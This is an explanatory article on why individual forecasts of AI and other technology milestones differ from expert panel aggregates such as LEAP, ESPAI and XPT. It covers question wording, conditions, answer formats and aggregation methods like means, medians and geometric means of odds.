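# Why individual probability forecasts for future technology differ from expert panel aggregates

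## Individual forecasts, expert panels and the size of the gap

An individual forecast is a set of probabilities for when a technology will arrive, given by one person or by a small team that publishes under its own name. A panel aggregate is a single figure or curve that a survey's organizers compute from the separate forecasts of many people. Both concern a milestone, which is a defined technological achievement such as a commercial fusion power station or a computer program that can do any office job. The two often differ by decades, or by a factor of ten in probability. Most of the examples come from artificial intelligence (AI), because panels and individuals have forecast it so often and many of those milestones have since been reached.

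One such gap existed at the end of 2026. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting through surveys and tournaments, asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do intellectual work as well as skilled people. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert, the one in the middle of the ranked answers, gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will recognize AGI before 2100. If that happens, the median expert's central estimate for the year is 2050. The panel's superforecasters, who were among the most accurate participants in earlier tournaments mostly about short-range political questions, gave 80% and 2047.

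Individuals were publishing much earlier dates by November. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting team, thinks a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more cautious, and his median for full automation is 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

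These are three different milestones. LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The AI Futures Project's milestone concerns one occupation and arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. "Full automation" sounds broader than either. The conditions differ too, since the 2027 forecast excludes a deliberate slowdown and LEAP's question does not. The gap between 2027 and 2050 is therefore not a 23-year disagreement about one event.

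### Arrival curves, odds and aggregates

Suppose three engineers, Ana, Bruno and Carla, each give the probability that a fusion power station will have sold electricity for a full year by 2035, by 2050 and by 2100. Ana says 50%, 90% and 98%, Bruno says 5%, 50% and 85%, and Carla says 1%, 10% and 40%. A line drawn through one person's probabilities, plotted against the years, is that person's arrival curve, which statisticians call a cumulative distribution function. It shows the probability that the milestone has been reached by each year. The curve can never fall, because a milestone reached by 2035 has also been reached by 2050. The median year is when the curve reaches 50%, which is 2035 for Ana and 2050 for Bruno. Carla has no median year this century because her curve is still below 50% in 2100.

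Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. For 2035, Ana's odds are 1 to 1, Bruno's are 1 to 19 and Carla's are 1 to 99. Odds matter most when probabilities are small. For example, 0.1% and 1% are less than a percentage point apart, but their odds differ about tenfold. On a log-odds scale, which uses the logarithm of the odds, the step from 0.1% to 1% is as long as the step from 50% to 91%.

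The three engineers' probabilities for 2035 can be combined into a single panel figure by taking their average (mean aggregation), which gives about 19%, or the middle value (median aggregation), which gives 5%. Ana's 50% is less than three times the mean but ten times the median, although the engineers' beliefs are the same in both cases.

LEAP's AGI forecast is conditional, so comparing it with an ordinary forecast takes an extra step. Its median year of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or about 40%. The conditional forecast also had a 25% mark at 2039 and a 75% mark at 2065, which become roughly 20% and 60%. The resulting curve crosses 50% in the late 2050s, several years after the headline date of 2050. This calculation is approximate because the panelist with the median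 probability need not be the one with the median year.

The same step allows a fairer comparison with the AI Futures Project. Lifland and colleagues also forecast when AI will be able to automate all white-collar work, which is their closest milestone to LEAP's AGI. They gave a 35–65% chance that it will arrive before 2028, while the LEAP figure for AGI is about 20% by 2039. The gap is still very large even with better-matched milestones.

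### The three main panels

The oldest of the three is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts runs among authors at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. (The same page calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which the 2023 count contradicts.) AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the methods of the 2023 round. The team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone from six publication venues whose contact details it could find. Earlier rounds had drawn on two venues. About 15% took part, and they were paid $50 for roughly 15 minutes of work, regardless of accuracy. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, in randomly assigned versions. For instance, some gave a probability for a fixed year, while others gave a year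 for a fixed probability. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) combined the answers into aggregate curves, which gave at least a 50% chance that AI would reach several milestones by 2028. Each round recruits afresh, so a shift between rounds reflects both changes of opinion and changes in who answered.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its main subject was the risk of catastrophe from nuclear weapons, engineered disease and AI up to 2100, but participants also answered dozens of shorter-range questions. The two main groups were superforecasters and 80 experts. Only 32 of the experts specialized in AI, and the rest had worked on nuclear, biological, climate or general long-run risks. The questions about risks up to 2100 may not resolve for decades, so the organizers could not rely on paying for accurate answers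 to them. According to the Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, they offered bonuses for persuasive written reasons and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. Even so, few people changed their minds. The work was demanding, and a commenter on the announcement cited dropout rates of 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters, so the experts who finished may not be typical.

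XPT also produced unconditional forecasts of when AGI would arrive, judged by whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that it exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the median probabilities from about 30 superforecasters were 1.0% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and about 75% by 2100. They answered before the release of ChatGPT.

LEAP, which has run since June 2025, differs from both because it surveys the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists), along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Participants receive a survey of five or six questions about once a month, and the organizers plan to continue for at least three years. They pay experts $2,000 and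 superforecasters $1,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy. The prizes are based on a scoring rule under which forecasters do best on average by stating their true beliefs. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

LEAP's main advantage for explaining a gap is that it surveys the same people repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing, selection and anchoring (the influence of the first number a respondent sees) as general weaknesses of expert surveys, and suggests that following the same people may help to separate real changes of view from noise. Repeating the survey doesn't correct for who chose to join. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, made up 14% of those invited to LEAP but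 28% of respondents, while staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this and found that the main results barely changed.

"Expert" means something different in each panel. An ESPAI expert has published AI research, an XPT expert may have spent a career on pandemics, and more than half of LEAP's experts work in economics or policy. It is unclear how much this matters, but within LEAP the four kinds of expert gave similar forecasts that rarely differed by a statistically significant amount.

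### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

Most panelists' forecasts differ from their own panel's aggregate. In 2025 LEAP's organizers asked experts for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said more than 81% (odds of over 4 to 1) and another quarter said less than 30% (odds of 3 to 7). Even the middle half of the experts therefore spanned a factor of about ten in odds. They all answered the same question for the same pay at about the same time, so differences in wording, pay or timing can't explain the spread, though experts may have interpreted the question differently. Experts also disagreed on other questions. Across all those that let experts express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attributed 51% of the total variation to disagreement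 between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. AI Impacts likewise found that individual forecasts in ESPAI varied widely around the aggregate curve.

An outsider can differ from a panel, as the AI Futures Project does from LEAP, and this is the comparison readers usually see in the news. The two forecasts may differ in the milestone, the date they were made, the assumptions, the hours of work behind them and the reward, all at once. Survey methods also cannot correct for a selection effect. A forecast of 2027 attracts more readers than one close to the panel's, so the outsiders the public hears about will tend to be far from the panel even if outsiders as a whole are not. Outsiders also disagree with each other. In the discussion that Patel hosted, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert,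 while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%.

Forecasts can also differ between groups. In XPT, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. LEAP's experts expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while the public expected 50%. These comparisons are between aggregates, so they cannot show how aggregation changes a forecast. Much of the evidence about accuracy nevertheless comes from comparing groups. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to prefer some groups to others on recent AI, but it is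 weak evidence that a lone forecaster will beat a panel of similar people.

### The explanations and what would follow from each

Two simple explanations should be checked first, since neither requires anyone to be mistaken about the future. The forecasters may have answered different questions. If so, the gap should shrink when the individual and the panel answer the same wording, and similar people randomly assigned different wordings should disagree by a comparable amount. ESPAI's random assignment makes the second check possible. The gap may also come from how the forecasts were aggregated, as it partly did with Ana. If so, recomputing the aggregate from the same raw answers by another method should change the size of the gap.

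Neglect of long-run progress is the explanation most favorable to the bold individual forecaster among those that concern people's judgment. It holds that panelists give too little weight to how far a technology can move when its improvement compounds over many years. If so, milestones should tend to arrive before the panel's dates, and the errors should grow with the length of the forecast and the speed of improvement. The same pattern should appear in other technologies that improved at a steady compound rate. Where progress stalled, forecasters who projected the old trend forward should have done worse. Averaging forecasts would not correct the panel's error, because it cancels only errors that differ from person to person. Todd's results are in the predicted direction, but 18 months is a short time to test a claim about the long run, and people who had not followed the latest systems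 would have made the same error.

Overconfidence is instead a reason to doubt the individual forecast. An overconfident forecaster gives ranges that are too narrow, or probabilities too close to 0% or 100%, for what they know. Their arrival curve is then too steep, wherever its middle lies. This should produce misses both among people who were sure that a technology was imminent and among those who were sure it was a century away. Overconfident forecasters should also be poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities don't match how often the events happen. For example, clearly fewer than nine in ten of the events they called 90% likely would occur. A run of milestones that all arrived early would be evidence that overconfidence isn't the full explanation.

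People usually mention information and incentives together. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of five groups of forecasters, shows that both apply to leaders of AI companies, who see the next generation of systems before anyone else and can raise money by talking those systems up. Unlike a gap caused by incentives, a gap caused by information should open when news arrives and narrow once the panel has the same news. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast to 2027 largely because of a report on the pace of work at Anthropic, and LEAP's panelists had answered months before. Panels do change their forecasts when their organizers ask again. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, among people who answered LEAP's question about AI's importance in 2040 both in mid-2025 and in spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a scale up to 10, and the superforecasters'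 rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

If incentives cause the gap, it should persist after forecasters share facts. It should also vary with what each forecaster stands to gain. For example, the same person would give one number on stage and another in private, or change their number when money starts to depend on accuracy. Selection can produce a similar pattern, because someone who already expects AI soon is more likely to found an AI company and would sincerely give an early date without any reward.

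Several of these causes can operate in a single case, and the outcome of one forecast will seldom show which ones did. If AI systems become superhuman researchers in 2027, the AI Futures Project will have been right, but the reason could be better information, a sounder view of compounding progress, or a bold guess that happened to be correct. Distinguishing these explanations requires many forecasts by the same people, including some with distant dates and at least a few about technologies that disappointed.

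## Checking that both forecasts answer the same question

Two forecasts can look like a disagreement when the forecasters were answering different questions. Five steps will find most such cases:

1. Definition: write out what would have to happen for each forecast to come true.
2. Condition: note anything that either forecaster took for granted, such as the absence of a major war.
3. Statistic: find out whether each number is a median, a most likely year or a share of people.
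4. Resolution rule: find out who will decide whether the milestone has arrived, and how.
5. Answer format: find out whether each forecaster gave a probability for a fixed year or a year for a fixed probability.

The definition comes first because arithmetic can often correct for a different condition or statistic, but not for a different milestone.

### Definition

The clearest measurement of what a definition can do comes from ESPAI. In October 2023, AI Impacts gave random subsets of its respondents one of two descriptions of human-level AI. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both descriptions came with instructions to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and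 to think about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), report a 50% date of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. Earlier rounds had similar gaps:

| Survey round | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

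The order of the dates is odd, as is the gap between them. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation could not be automated, and FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI.

Nobody knows why the answers differ so much. The preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), gives several possible reasons. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so the FAOL group may have allowed for wars and other disasters. This can't explain much of the gap. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, puts the 20% point of the published FAOL curve at 2051, so the FAOL forecast for 2047 is below 20%, while the HLMI forecast is 50%. For the condition alone to lower the forecast from 50% to 20%, respondents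 would have to think a major disruption to science at least 60% likely, and believe that it would rule out full automation by 2047.

Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Their other answers give this little support. When the FAOL group had to name an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the largest category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Some people may also have dated the adoption of AI instead of its feasibility, despite the instructions. That would add decades to the forecasts of anyone who expects employers or governments to move slowly.

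The order of the questions is harder to rule out as a cause of the gap between the FAOL and HLMI forecasts. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then of an occupation they had named themselves as especially difficult to automate. A consistent person can't put FAOL earlier than the last of these dates. The survey didn't prompt the HLMI group to look for the hardest task. A future survey could test the effect of this by asking for the hardest task just before the HLMI question.

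Another result suggests the HLMI date is closer to what researchers see in their own work. AI Impacts also asked researchers how far their area had moved toward human-level performance since they joined it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 years to human level, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. However, each answer covered only one area of AI, and the last area to reach human level could take much longer than the typical one.

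Adamczewski found that people report the HLMI date far more often than the other, and proposed treating the two questions as measurements of the same thing. The combined curve, which uses the median answer, reaches 50% in 2073. The claim that "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" therefore reflects only one of the two wordings. A forecast of 2040 is 7, 33 or 76 years earlier than the panel's, depending on whether it is compared with the HLMI date, the combined date or the other question's date.

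LEAP's definition of AGI looks easier to meet than HLMI. It leaves out physical work, requires success on 90% of tasks rather than all of them, and allows AI to cost five times as much as human labor. It is stricter in requiring that the system be on sale and beat a 90th-percentile professional, but these two requirements probably don't outweigh the rest. Yet LEAP's experts gave a later date in 2026 than ESPAI's respondents gave for HLMI in 2023, so correcting for the definition can make a gap larger. The Forecasting Research Institute also printed a different definition in a footnote to its results, which dates AGI to the first year when a system on the market does better than the best human at nearly all non-physical work. Beating the best human is much harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional, but the footnote has no cost limit. The fuller definition in the main text is the better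 one to cite with the 2050 date, because the institute presents it as the criteria for the question.

### Condition

LEAP asked how likely AGI is to arrive before 2100, and when it will arrive if it does. The headline date of 2050 is the median only if AGI arrives before 2100. The forecast chance of that is 80%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (80% of 50%), and the median without that condition is in the late 2050s.

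We can find that median more exactly by dividing 50% by 80%, which gives 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional forecast's 50% point at 2050 and its 75% point at 2065. A straight line between the two points puts the median in 2057 or 2058, so the condition alone moves the date by seven or eight years.

The size of the correction depends heavily on the first answer. If the experts had given a 95% chance of AGI before 2100 and the same three years, the median would have moved only to about 2052. At 60% it would have moved past 2065, and below 50% it would not have fallen in this century, although the headline figure would still have been 2050.

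Multiplying a panel's two median answers can poorly approximate its median forecast. Suppose a panel has three members. One gives AGI a 95% chance before 2100 and, if it comes, a 90% chance of coming by 2050. Another gives 80% and 20%, and the last gives 40% and 50%. The median answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the members' own chances of AGI by 2050 are about 86%, 16% and 20%, with a median of 20%. The two results match if the members rank in the same order on both answers, with those who think AGI more likely also expecting it sooner, because the same member then gives both median answers. Forecasts for AGI probably come close to this pattern, but confirming it would require the individual answers.

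Other conditions are harder to remove. The LEAP calculation needs no further information, because if AGI doesn't arrive before 2100, it doesn't arrive by 2050. A forecast that assumes no slowdown does need more information, because AI could still arrive during a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of some milestone by 2028 if nobody slows AI down, and a 70% chance that nobody does. The overall probability is at least 35%. It could be as high as 65% if the milestone were certain to arrive by 2028 despite a slowdown, though a figure near the bottom of the range is much more plausible. For HLMI, we can't calculate even a range like this, because AI Impacts did not ask how likely a major disruption to science is.

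Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked AI experts and economists to forecast US economic growth, both overall and assuming rapid AI progress by 2030. For the late 2040s, the median AI expert forecast growth of 3.0% a year overall and 5.3% assuming rapid progress. The median economist forecast 2.5% and 3.5%. Quoting the AI experts' 5.3% without the assumption would present growth they consider unlikely as their overall forecast.

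### Statistic

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within about three years. Many readers took the year in the title as the group's central estimate. In November 2025 the group added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year at publication and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

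The most likely year comes before the median whenever a forecaster thinks that a technology could arrive soon but could also take a very long time. For example, a forecaster might give a 5% chance of arrival in 2026, 15% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spread the other 50% thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, even though the forecaster sees an 80% chance that the technology will not exist by the end of that year. The median is the end of 2030. Someone who compares "2027" with a panel's median of 2050 would therefore overstate the disagreement by three or four years. That matters little when the gap is more than twenty years, but it is a large part of the gap between two people who both expect AGI around 2030.

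The note applies to the 2025 scenario. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast is that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, which is a much stronger claim than calling 2027 the most likely single year.

Different points on one curve can be even further apart. ESPAI's 2023 curve for HLMI reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Both dates are correct summaries of the panel, so a writer could cite the first to show that AI researchers agree with *AI 2027*, or the second to show that they don't. Adamczewski recommends giving two points instead of a single median year. For the combined curve, these are a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

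The share of experts who expect an outcome can also be mistaken for the probability of that outcome. Murphy and colleagues write that 23% of LEAP's experts expect AI to saturate the FrontierMath problems by 2030. They counted the experts whose central estimate was a score of at least 90%. If every expert had given such a score a 40% chance, the share would have been zero, because nobody's central estimate would have reached 90%.

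### Resolution rule

Another 23% figure in the same LEAP report led to a public correction. The organizers described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI can write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compress years of research into months or days, and no freelance software engineer can outperform it. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely match this scenario and a 28% chance that it would most closely match the slow one.

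The organizers had asked the panelists what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of AI progress, not how probable each scenario was. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, pointed out that a predicted share of votes doesn't reveal a probability. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote is compatible with a 70% or a 90% chance that he wins. In Bouchard's other example, forecasters predict what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. The sensible answers are close to 0% or 100%, whatever the chance of an eruption.

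titotal, a blogger on the Effective Altruism Forum, then separated three questions that the report had run together in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025):

- What is the probability that progress will be rapid?
- What is the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The survey asked for the share. The report's main text described the answers as if the organizers had asked about the probability of rapid progress, while a footnote described a probability about the panel's choice.

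An expert might believe that there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and that the panel will choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% probability if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 36%. To estimate the share of panelists who would choose "rapid", titotal imagined a panel of 57 people, 49 of whom would choose it if progress were rapid and 11 if it were not. (The post gives 13 at one point, but only 11 fits its results.) The probability-weighted average is about 20 people, or 35% of the panel. That is the best answer under LEAP's scoring, which penalizes the square of the error. If the organizers had penalized the size of the error instead of its square, the best answer would have been 11 people, or about 20%. The same expert could therefore correctly answer 23%, 36%, 35% or 20%, depending on the question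 and the scoring rule.

The calculation also works in reverse. If an expert expects the same 49 and 11 votes and answers that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", their own probability of rapid progress is about 6%, but it is 23% if they expect the panel to be unanimous and correct. The published average is compatible with both probabilities, whose odds differ by a factor of about five.

It is also unclear which question the panelists thought they were answering. The scenarios took up three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and one superforecaster later said they had misread the question. If most panelists gave their own probability of rapid progress, the report's original wording happened to be nearly correct.

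The institute asked its unusual question because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and without an agreed answer it could not score the forecasts or reward accuracy. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, added that a stubborn panelist who will always say "rapid" can still make a useful forecast of what everyone else will say. Both defenses are reasonable, but they justify only asking the question, not reading the answers as probabilities of the scenarios. A panelist who answers 50% may be unsure how AI will progress but expect the panel to agree, or may expect the panel to be divided whatever happens. Karger also argued that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, because each rests on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted this.

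By early December 2025 the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. titotal suggested asking experts for their own probabilities alongside a scorable question about the panel.

Karger and colleagues used the same scenarios in their economic survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, but asked for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each one the best match. The average for the rapid scenario was 14.0% among economists, 12.6% among superforecasters and 18.1% among the public. All three are lower than LEAP's 23%, as we would expect if LEAP's panelists had answered the question as written, because some people will choose "rapid" even if most don't. But the two surveys had different participants, and that alone could easily produce a gap of this size.

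Bouchard also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the slow one includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes and AI that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The survey offered no scenario in which progress nearly stops, so the options may have raised panelists' expectations. One of the report's authors replied that the "best matching" wording lets the slow scenario cover any slower outcome too, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. Bouchard considered that scenario AGI or close to it.

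This disagreement also matters for LEAP's AGI date, because AGI will count as having arrived only when most of the panel agrees that it has. Panelists give the probability of an event, so the problem with vote shares doesn't arise. But if informed people can't agree whether a written description already fits the AI of 2025, a majority may take years to recognize AGI after the first confident announcements. An individual who says "AGI by 2030" usually means that it will exist by then in their own judgment. Part of the gap between such a forecast and LEAP's could come from the delay panelists expect before a majority recognizes AGI, and nobody has measured how long they expect that delay to be.

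### Answer format

A forecaster can give the probability that a milestone will arrive by 2043, or the year by which it is 50% likely to arrive. Both answers describe a point on the same arrival curve, but in ESPAI, the format changed the forecasts. AI Impacts randomly assigned half of its respondents to give probabilities for fixed years (usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, but 10, 20 and 40 for HLMI) and the other half to give years for fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%). For HLMI, the fixed-year group's curve reached 50% after 34 years (2057), and the fixed-probability group's curve reached it after 17 (2040). The respondents came from the same population and answered in the same month, so the format must have caused nearly all of this difference.

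The effect also appears in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. Adamczewski gives the example of AI that can do the job of a retail salesperson. When asked about 2043, the median respondent gave a 50% chance, but about 85% of the people asked to name the year with a 50% chance gave an earlier year. For 2073, the median probability was 90%, but at least 85% of the people asked for the year with a 90% chance gave an earlier one.

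The same pattern appeared in ESPAI in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The 2047 date for HLMI therefore combines the answers of two groups that gave quite different forecasts. The cause of the difference is also unknown, but respondents may take the years in the question as a hint about what is reasonable, or they may find it easier to name an early year than to assign a high probability to one.

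Comparing forecasts over time is safer when the question format stays the same. In 2022 the combined forecast put HLMI 37 years away. A year later, even the format that produces late dates put it 34 years away, so the format did not cause the shift toward earlier dates.

Individuals usually name a year, as Erdil did with a median of 2040 for full automation. The XPT organizers collected probabilities that AGI would exist by 2030, 2050 and 2100. If the ESPAI result carries over, an individual would seem more optimistic than the XPT panel even if both held the same beliefs. A reader can reduce the problem by asking the individual for probabilities for the same years the panel used, although someone who has already announced a date will probably choose probabilities that fit it.

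The answer format can have a far larger effect when probabilities are very small. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. One of LEAP's authors replied that this problem is particular to measuring low probabilities, which seems right. The survey is a reason to distrust tenfold differences between probabilities far below 1%, but it gives little reason to doubt a disagreement between 20% and 60%.

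Background figures printed beside a question may influence the answers too. LEAP's panelists saw an estimate that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours in late 2024, and their median forecast for 2030 was 18%. The researchers who produced the estimate later revised it, and Murphy and colleagues now use 4.1% as the starting point. The panel's forecast is nine times the figure it saw but only about four times the revised one. We cannot tell whether panelists shown the newer figure would have kept the 18% forecast or the ninefold growth.

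## How combining many forecasts changes the result

Suppose three people give 2%, 10% and 90% as the probability that some technology will exist by 2045. Their average is 34%, which is at least 24 percentage points away from each person's forecast. Averaging alone can produce a gap this large, even when all three people read the question in the same way, think hard about it and report exactly what they believe.

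### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

Mean aggregation gives the 34%, while median aggregation would give 10%. A third formula, the geometric mean of odds, works on odds instead of probabilities. For n people, multiply their odds together, take the nth root, and convert the result back to a probability:

combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

probability = combined odds ÷ (1 + combined odds)

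The three people's odds are 2/98, 10/90 and 90/10. Their product is about 0.0204, and its cube root, the geometric mean of the odds, is about 0.273. Converting these odds to a probability gives 0.273 ÷ 1.273, or about 21%. Averaging the log-odds gives the same answer.

The formulas differ most in how far one extreme forecast can move the result:

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
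|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 10%, 90% | 34% | 10% | 21% |
| 0.02%, 10%, 90% | 33% | 10% | 5.5% |
| 2%, 10%, 99.9% | 37% | 10% | 57% |

In the second row, the most doubtful person's forecast changes from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5,000. The mean barely moves, because the two probabilities are less than two percentage points apart, but the geometric mean of odds falls by about three quarters. That drop is appropriate if the person has strong grounds for 1 in 5,000, but not if they typed a tiny number to mean "very unlikely".

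A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean of odds zero regardless of the other answers, and if another answer is 100%, the mean is undefined. Adamczewski ran into this with ESPAI, where many respondents gave exactly 0% or 100%. Answers beyond some limit can be replaced with the limit itself, but the result then depends heavily on the limit. For human-level AI, the ordinary mean was roughly equal to the geometric mean of odds with limits of 10% and 90%. Adamczewski considered this an extreme degree of distrust in the answers, since AI Impacts had explicitly asked half of the respondents for the dates by which they saw a 10% and a 90% chance.

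Panels combine forecasts in different ways. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each ESPAI respondent's three answers and took the mean of the curves, while LEAP and XPT usually report medians. An individual's forecast can therefore be close to one panel's aggregate and far from another's, even when the members of both panels hold the same range of views.

### The typical panelist and the average

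The largest difference between mean and median in ESPAI comes from the question about full automation of labor (FAOL). In 2023, AI Impacts asked part of its sample for the probability of this within 10, 20 and 50 years. Adamczewski lists the raw answers, before any curve-fitting, alongside those for HLMI, the version about tasks:

| Years ahead | FAOL mean | FAOL median | HLMI mean | HLMI median |
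|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 0% | 18% | 10% |
| 20 | 12% | 2% | 35% | 30% |
| 40 | not asked | not asked | 55% | 50% |
| 50 | 25% | 10% | not asked | not asked |

AI researchers' median answer for the chance of full automation within 50 years was 10%, while their average was 25%. At least half of those who answered the question said 10% or less, so someone who gives 10% is typical of the panel. That person still looks like a sceptic beside the average, because their odds are only a third as high. The relative gap is larger at 20 years, where the typical answer was 2%, with odds about a seventh of the average's.

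A minority who gave high probabilities raises the mean. At least 15% of respondents gave 60% or more for the 50-year question, and their answers contribute at least 9 of the mean's 25 percentage points. At least 15% said 0%, but they can't lower the mean by nearly as much, because no one can answer below zero. When most answers are near one end of the scale, those far from that end pull the mean toward them.

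As with Ana's forecast for fusion power, the formula also affects how bold a person looks. A forecast of 60% is a little over twice the mean but six times the median. Both comparisons are valid, but the median better shows what a typical AI researcher thinks, while the mean is the average of all the forecasts. Most news stories about expert surveys are about what a typical expert thinks, yet for ESPAI they have generally used the mean.

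These raw figures come only from the fixed-year group. The fixed-probability group was again more optimistic, with a median of 40 years for a 10% chance of full automation and 70 years for a 50% chance. For HLMI, the mean and median are close enough that the choice between them matters much less.

A median can mislead too. When Adamczewski plotted everyone's probability of full automation by 2080 and by 2100, the answers formed two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. Suppose 51 of 100 people say 5% and the other 49 say 95%. The median is 5% and the mean is 49%. If two people switch from 5% to 95%, the median rises to 95%, while the mean rises only to 51%. When opinion is split like this, no single figure represents the group, and the only informative summary is one that shows both clusters.

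### Why a panel's curve is wider than its members' curves

Arrival dates raise a further problem, because a panel's curve has a width as well as a middle. Suppose Dana expects a technology in 10 years, with a standard deviation of 5 years. (The standard deviation measures how far outcomes typically fall from the expected one, and its square is the variance.) Emil expects the same technology in 50 years, with a standard deviation of 15. If we average their probabilities for every year, the law of total variance gives the spread of the result:

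total variance = average of the members' own variances + variance of their expected dates

Dana's and Emil's forecasts have standard deviations of 5 and 15 years, so their variances are 25 and 225, which average 125. Their expected dates each lie 20 years from the joint average of 30, so the variance between them is 400. The curve meant to represent them both therefore has a variance of 525, just over three quarters of which comes from their disagreement. Its standard deviation is about 23 years, larger than either forecaster's.

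Every member of a panel can therefore be more confident than the panel's curve. Dana would seem far too confident next to it, but so would Emil and most members of any panel that disagrees this much, so a curve narrower than the panel's is weak evidence of overconfidence.

It is also possible to average the years. Take the date at which each person reaches 10%, average those dates, and do the same at 50%, 90% and every other probability. If both forecasts are bell-shaped, the results in years from now are:

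| Curve | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| Emil | 31 | 50 | 69 |
| Average of their probabilities | 6 | 20 | 63 |
| Average of their years | 17 | 30 | 43 |

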